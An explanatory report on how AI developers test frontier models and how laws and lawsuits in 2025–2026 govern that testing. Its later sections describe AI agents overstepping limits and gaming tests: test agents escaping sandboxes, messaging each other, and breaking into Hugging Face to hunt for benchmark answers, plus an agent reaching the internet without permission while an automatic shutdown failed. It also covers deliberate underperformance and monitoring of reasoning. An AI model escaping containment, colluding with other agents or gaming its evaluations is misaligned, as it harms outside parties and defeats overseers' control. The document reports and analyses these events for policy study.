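Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had signed at Seoul but were not among the twelve. Nine of the frameworks covered how often to test, in quite different ways. Naver aimed to test every quarter, and sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Microsoft planned a quick assessment during pretraining, another afterwards and a third before deployment, with a repeat at least every six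 months. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, planned to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations only after a model scored above 50% on a programming benchmark.

### Recorded lapses

Few outsiders could see whether the companies kept to their schedules, so much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several instances where it had not fully followed it. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to document changes to its tests. The company considered the effect on safety minimal, according to the website AI Productivity.

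The same disclosure reported a failure that matters more than the delay. Some of the evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although the 2023 policy had promised elicitation close to the best the company could do. A test run on time without such techniques can miss an ability that a slightly later, better test would find. Anthropic judged that its models were still well below the thresholds.

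Anthropic also left at least one promise unfulfilled. A forum post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, points out that the company had said it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures after an upcoming report by the research organisation RAND. The report came out in May 2024, but the list never appeared.

Governments had trouble getting access to models for their own tests. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves.

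### Employees' complaints about OpenAI

If a company tests a model in private, its employees may be the only people who know how well it did so. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had substantial non-public information about their models' abilities and risks, and only weak obligations to share it with governments. They added that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

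The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee on its board. The hotline met part of the letter's request, but it was not independent of the company.

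A more specific complaint followed in July, when The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into one week before the model's launch that May, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been long enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the schedule was tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

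The Wall Street Journal added in September that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results. According to its sources, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's August report on GPT-4o rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, the highest rating at which the framework permitted release. By that rating, OpenAI had followed its rule, but the accounts suggest that it released the model before its staff had finished working out the rating.

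In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months previously. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week to test o3 before its planned release. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

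In the same report, former employees also said that OpenAI often tested an earlier checkpoint instead of the version it released. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticized its testing of versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. OpenAI had promised these tests in 2023 to see the worst case, but had apparently run them only to a limited extent and on an older model.

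OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster, that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models, and that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning in such tests. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Within days of the article, OpenAI published its revised framework, which gives fine-tuning as an example of what the company would do if it planned to release a model's weights.

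Automation is a reasonable answer for benchmarks, but it is less convincing for elicitation and for trials with human participants, which depend on people trying different approaches. OpenAI itself treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound, and less time is likely to lower that bound. Most of the people who complained were anonymous, and none of these reports describes a disaster that longer testing would have prevented. But the complaints came from several groups over ten months, and OpenAI disputed their conclusion more than their claim that the schedule had been shortened.

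### METR's argument that release is too late

The complaints concerned the last weeks before a release. In January 2025 METR argued that testing timed to the release misses some of the most serious risks, however thorough it is. Tests before sale make sense for cars, toys and medicines, because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, in three ways:

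- Someone may steal the weights and use the model without any of its safeguards.
- Employees may misuse the model, for ideological reasons or for gain.
- The model itself may pursue goals its developers did not intend. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to other computers or win people over to help it, and this could happen even during training.

METR compared AI with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where governments require strong security long before anyone deploys a product. It also argued that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can end misuse by withdrawing a model from the public or no longer using it internally, but a thief can still take the weights even if the company never uses the model again.

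Like Shevlane and colleagues, METR therefore asked companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and to test the model before staff use it widely. It also wanted better security, closer monitoring of internal use and more disclosure about unreleased models. METR acknowledged that disclosure can conflict with security, since thieves may not look for a model they do not know about. It also acknowledged that tests before release still prevent many harms.

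The argument for early testing is weaker when models are less capable. If a model is too weak to help with a weapon or act on its own, a thief gains little that is dangerous, and testing before release may be enough. Timing matters more as models improve, and developers can't be sure when a stolen model would be dangerous without testing early. Testing doesn't stop theft by itself, so the argument supports early tests mainly as a way to decide how much security a model needs. Anthropic's 2023 policy already followed this reasoning, with separate safeguards for possessing a dangerous model and for deploying it.

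### Claude Opus 4: when tests could not rule out danger

Until 2025 developers could usually argue that a model was safe because it failed capability tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that researchers expected this argument to stop working soon. OpenAI's o1-preview had already scored 75% on a test of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, predicted that the argument would fail within a year. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards worked.

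Anthropic reached that point in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

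Under the standard of proof from October 2024, that uncertainty was enough to require stronger safeguards, so Anthropic increased its protection against theft of the weights and added filters to block help with these weapons. It concluded from its tests that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, and it kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, at ASL-2.

The decision shows that an inconclusive test can lead to action if a company has settled in advance who bears the burden of proof. A rule that required proof of danger would have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 with the old safeguards. But this was a fairly easy case, because the new safeguards were ready. If they had not been, the same rule would have delayed the release. A revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release, had also narrowed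 the ASL-3 security requirement by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the safeguards had to stop.

### What the published results left out

Outsiders had to judge such decisions from the reports companies publish with new models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked how much these reports disclose. They compared three from spring 2025, OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Two of the researchers independently rated most of the tests, and all three then settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

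The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. No report met the criteria for giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, or stating concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic's report on Opus 4, for example, covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not show any of them, so a reader could not tell whether they tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

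Some of the missing details could change how a reader understands a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models and left out human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments when asked to choose one correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A company that used the easier version to decide whether a new model needed full testing could have missed the improvement.

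These three reports were among the most detailed available, and the comparison covers only one kind of test in one area of risk. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, so Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts of an example, or showing everything to an independent reviewer who can publicly vouch for the tests. STREAM also asks companies to state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, which would help outsiders assess complaints like those about OpenAI.

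Even if a developer disclosed all its test results, concluding from them that a model is safe would require assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend. A developer who concludes that a model is safe because it failed a test task assumes that the developer has thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions with help from experts who know how attackers work. They see no current way to justify them for a model acting on its own, because it might find a method that no human tester had considered or deliberately underperform on the test.

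They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions for review by outside experts, and that development of high-risk systems stop if the assumptions are not very likely to hold. They also believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so the rule could halt much of the most advanced work. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without a halt, a likelihood the tests cannot measure. The disclosure requirement is easier to accept, because a developer can list its assumptions without proving them.

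## 2025 and 2026: laws on testing, rewritten company promises and the first lawsuits

By early 2026, laws in California and the European Union required the largest AI developers to do some of what they had previously only promised. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two state laws let each developer decide what to test for and how often, while the EU's rules set some standards for the tests.

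### What the three laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the testing duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

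SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, and reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The law does not specify which tests to run or how often, and it does not require testing during training.

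When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public may never learn what the company found in a model it did not release.

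New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions as California's law and requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay for the office and may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with it.

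The EU AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

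Under the Code, independent evaluators must test each new frontier model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving testers at least 20 business days before release, whereas some testers of OpenAI's o3 had reported having less than a week. Testers should also have enough computing power and staff and, where security allows, a version of the model with few refusals. The Code is the only one of the three sets of rules that calls for tests during development. These are lighter evaluations at trigger points that each company chooses for itself, such as a given amount of training computation.

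The EU rules are weaker on internal use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that the rules don't cover a model it never sells, even if its own researchers use it every day.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
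|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computation used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Testing during training | Not required | Not required | Lighter tests at points the company chooses |
| Internal use | Framework must cover it; confidential summaries to the state | Framework must cover it; confidential summaries to the state | Unclear for models the company never releases |
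| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general and the new office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

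For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and about $1 million per violation in California.

### Federal law and agreements

No federal statute appears to require developers to run capability evaluations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to report the results of safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The federal arrangements that remained were voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to give a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release.

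The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so to block one, an agency would have to win in court or Congress would have to override it by statute.

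In July 2026 Representative Lori Trahan's office published the FRONTIER Act, a bill for a national system. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license private organisations to review them. Under the text of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), these organisations would assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks and risk monitoring are adequate. Neither state law provides for such an assessment.

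### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

SB 53 indirectly makes a company's promises enforceable. The legislature lists the topics that a framework must cover, and the company writes its own rules on each topic and must then follow them. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its rules or makes a materially misleading statement about whether it followed them. The law firm Davis Polk warns its clients that the law therefore creates a compliance risk beyond the disclosure requirement.

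In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, which broke its promise but had no legal consequence at the time. If a company's framework under SB 53 contained the same deadline, a three-day delay could count as a violation, and the fine would depend on how serious the violation was. The statute has a defence for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for failing to follow the framework.

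Under this approach, legislators do not need to know which test best detects a dangerous ability, and developers can adopt better tests without waiting for the law to be amended. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to test at fixed intervals is easier to break than a promise to test "as appropriate".

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about how to read a company's own rule. In February 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording of its own framework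 had been ambiguous, and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do.

A developer can also change the framework it is held to. Under both state laws, a company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need the state's approval, and neither law requires the new version to be as strict as the old one. In the EU, a signatory can rewrite its own framework but not the Code, and if it withdraws from the Code, it still has to comply with the Act.

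### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed this promise.

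The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

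One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could be less safe. Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that capability evaluations often gave unclear results, as they had for Claude Opus 4, which made it hard to persuade others that a threshold had been reached. It also doubted that any single company could build some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments.

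The argument about competitors has some force. If a rival would have an equally dangerous model within months, a pause by Anthropic would delay the danger only briefly, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to spend on safety afterwards. However, every developer can make the same argument. If three companies each believe they are level with the others, none meets a condition that applies only to the leader, and all three continue. The old promise at least gave rivals and governments something definite to match, while the new one depends on two judgements that Anthropic makes for itself.

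The change came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the law did little to prevent it. Anthropic had written a separate document, its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53, and described the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. So California probably could not have enforced the promise to pause even before the change, though the law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might apply to either document. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

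Criticism of Anthropic grew in the autumn. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement criticises Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

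The signatures are weak evidence about whether the old promise was good, because some signers want AI development to go faster and presumably would not have wanted Anthropic to pause at all. The charge of inconsistency is easier to assess because Anthropic's warnings and research are both public. Anthropic defends itself with the same argument about competitors.

Anthropic can still slow down without having promised to. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. But no outsider could require or enforce the delay.

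### Models below the compute cutoff

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate how much computation the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. If he is right, many of Anthropic's models may not be frontier models under California or New York law.

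Both state laws count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward their cutoff. If a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 8 × 10²⁵ is below the states' cutoff but eight times the EU's. If the developer later improves the model with another 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version is a frontier model under the state laws, even though no single stage came near the cutoff.

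According to backslashN (2026), in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. That rules out uncounted post-training, the simplest way the models might have exceeded the limit. They could still have exceeded it if the company built one release by continuing to train the previous one, as Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, suspects both Anthropic and OpenAI do. A figure for the latest run alone would then be lower than the total that the state laws count.

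The EU has a lower cutoff and also counts more kinds of computation. The Act's preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the state laws do not mention. This could matter a good deal because, according to 机器之心, Kaplan says developers still need vast amounts of computation for synthetic data and experiments. A Claude model could be well below 10²⁶ operations and still easily exceed the EU's cutoff.

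Anthropic probably remains covered by SB 53, which applies to any developer that has trained even one frontier model. McCandlish wrote only of "most" models, which Nesov points out is consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. But many of the law's duties apply to each model separately. For a model below the cutoff, SB 53 does not require a summary of risk assessments at release, reports to the state on internal use, or reports of critical safety incidents, though it encourages developers to report such incidents. Anthropic has long published test results for its major models, but it may be doing so voluntarily for the smaller ones.

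Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. These now account for so much of the progress that total training computation is a much poorer guide to ability than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the cutoff for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵ operations.

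If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, lowering the legal threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress. Legislators could instead base the threshold on ability, but then a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required it to assess the model. Computation has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts.

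The FRONTIER Act would set thresholds for a developer's spending on AI as well as its computation and revenue, which would make it harder for a rich company with efficient algorithms to avoid the law. However, the published summary mentions only a power to raise these thresholds, even though efficient training is a reason to lower the computation threshold.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a covered model. It has to consider whether developers can know in advance if a model will be covered and whether outsiders can verify that it is. Only the legislature can change the definition.

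The same disclosure worried people who want international limits on AI. backslashN argued that if frontier models no longer need large computing clusters, governments would find it harder to enforce such limits by monitoring them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be above 10²⁶ operations. Neither had figures for the strongest models.

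### Protection for staff who report a skipped test

If a company skips a test, the attorney general is unlikely to find out unless an employee reports it. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to fail to follow its own framework, which partly closes the gap in whistleblower law that AI company staff described in their June 2024 open letter.

Suppose a company's framework requires a test of whether a new model can help with biological weapons before staff may use it widely, and managers skip the test. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe this happened can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If the company had already deleted the requirement, the employee might have no violation to report. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents would still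 be protected, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. One missing test may not be enough to show that.

This second kind of protection covers only a narrow group of employees, but it applies to a frontier developer's foundation models of any size. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them every month and pass the reports to the company's officers and directors every quarter.

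If a worker sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The new rules protect reports to officials and colleagues but not to journalists or the public, so they fall short of what staff requested in 2024.

New York dropped planned whistleblower protections and an outside audit requirement from the RAISE Act before it became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, companies that sign the Code promise not to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen add that, from August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have enforceable protection and can report to the European AI Office online.

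### The lawsuits

The biggest legal action over testing so far relies on much older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court because its agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Florida had already sued OpenAI, but over the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. The state's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

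Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safety. He also claims that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments adequately. It also alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

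SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for much of this. It treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. Its other definitions of such an incident require catastrophic harm, stolen or altered weights that lead to injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposed a few customer datasets might not meet any of these definitions, but the Unfair Competition Law does not require physical harm.

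It also allows remedies that could matter more than a fine. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and repay money it obtained improperly. The civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but it could be far larger if each customer who received a misleading statement counted as a violation.

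OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said, in comments reported by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. His point about other labs is relevant to the claim of carelessness, since it is harder to blame one company for a problem that nobody has solved. It does not explain the difference between 80 incidents and 27, which would support the claim of deception if OpenAI led the public to believe that the 27 were all or most of the incidents.

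After the breach, a coalition of attorneys general from other states had demanded in a letter that OpenAI stop the tests that led to it until the company could show that it could run them safely. They also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter was not an order, but it pressed OpenAI to run fewer dangerous tests while SB 53 and the EU's rules were pushing companies to assess dangers thoroughly.

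On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies partly on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

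Those warnings may help show that the companies knew of the danger, but the nonprofits have a harder case than Bonta. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, while the attorney general doesn't have to meet that condition. The nonprofits are also asking a judge to stop an entire line of research at five companies, while Bonta is asking for changes at one. At the start of December, both cases were less than a month old and neither had gone to trial.

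## July to December 2026: tests that harmed outsiders, and whether testing should be limited

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Until then, people had argued mostly about how early and how thoroughly developers should test. The breach raised the question of whether some tests are too dangerous to run. By December, OpenAI had twice halted work on its strongest models, and Anthropic had cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

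### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve the flag. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it wanted to estimate the most its models could do, so it used versions that refused less and ran them without the filters that its public products use to block hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers designed to isolate a model from the internet and other systems.

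OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. Most of the activity came from a research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on this model exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's supporting software, reached the internet, and exchanged messages with agents working on other tasks. They then searched for the answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face because it seemed a likely place to find them.

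The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into four accounts on other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but it found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. An intruder with the same access and worse aims might have tampered with models that other companies download.

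Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped the activity and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about odd behaviour on OpenAI's network, and investigators connected it to the breach the next day.

OpenAI had earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff repaired it and let the hacking tests resume, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests. It calculates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be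 generous, because it uses the monitors as they stood in August, after the investigation.

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag from material published online. They kept looking for a full solution because they had read that the grader checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

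ExploitGym was therefore a poor measure of the skill it was designed to test, at least on the hardest tasks. The break-in was much better evidence of what the models could do. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and concluded that abilities seen in benchmarks carry over to real systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". California later sued OpenAI over the breach.

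### The August slowdown

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the slowdown in TIME the same day.

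The second reason for the slowdown was a test result. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. Critical is the top rating in OpenAI's safety framework. In cybersecurity, a model earns it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and described the pause as the company's first over safety.

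OpenAI required stronger isolation for the work it restarted, and it extended its monitors to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety at the company, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

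OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and said its safeguards were now strong enough for a release.

### The September halt

On 20 September an agent without permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. OpenAI's monitors caught this within 15 minutes, and reviewers received the alert three minutes later, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had given its staff 30 minutes to deal with the most serious alerts.

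On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services continued as usual. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the August improvements had not been enough.

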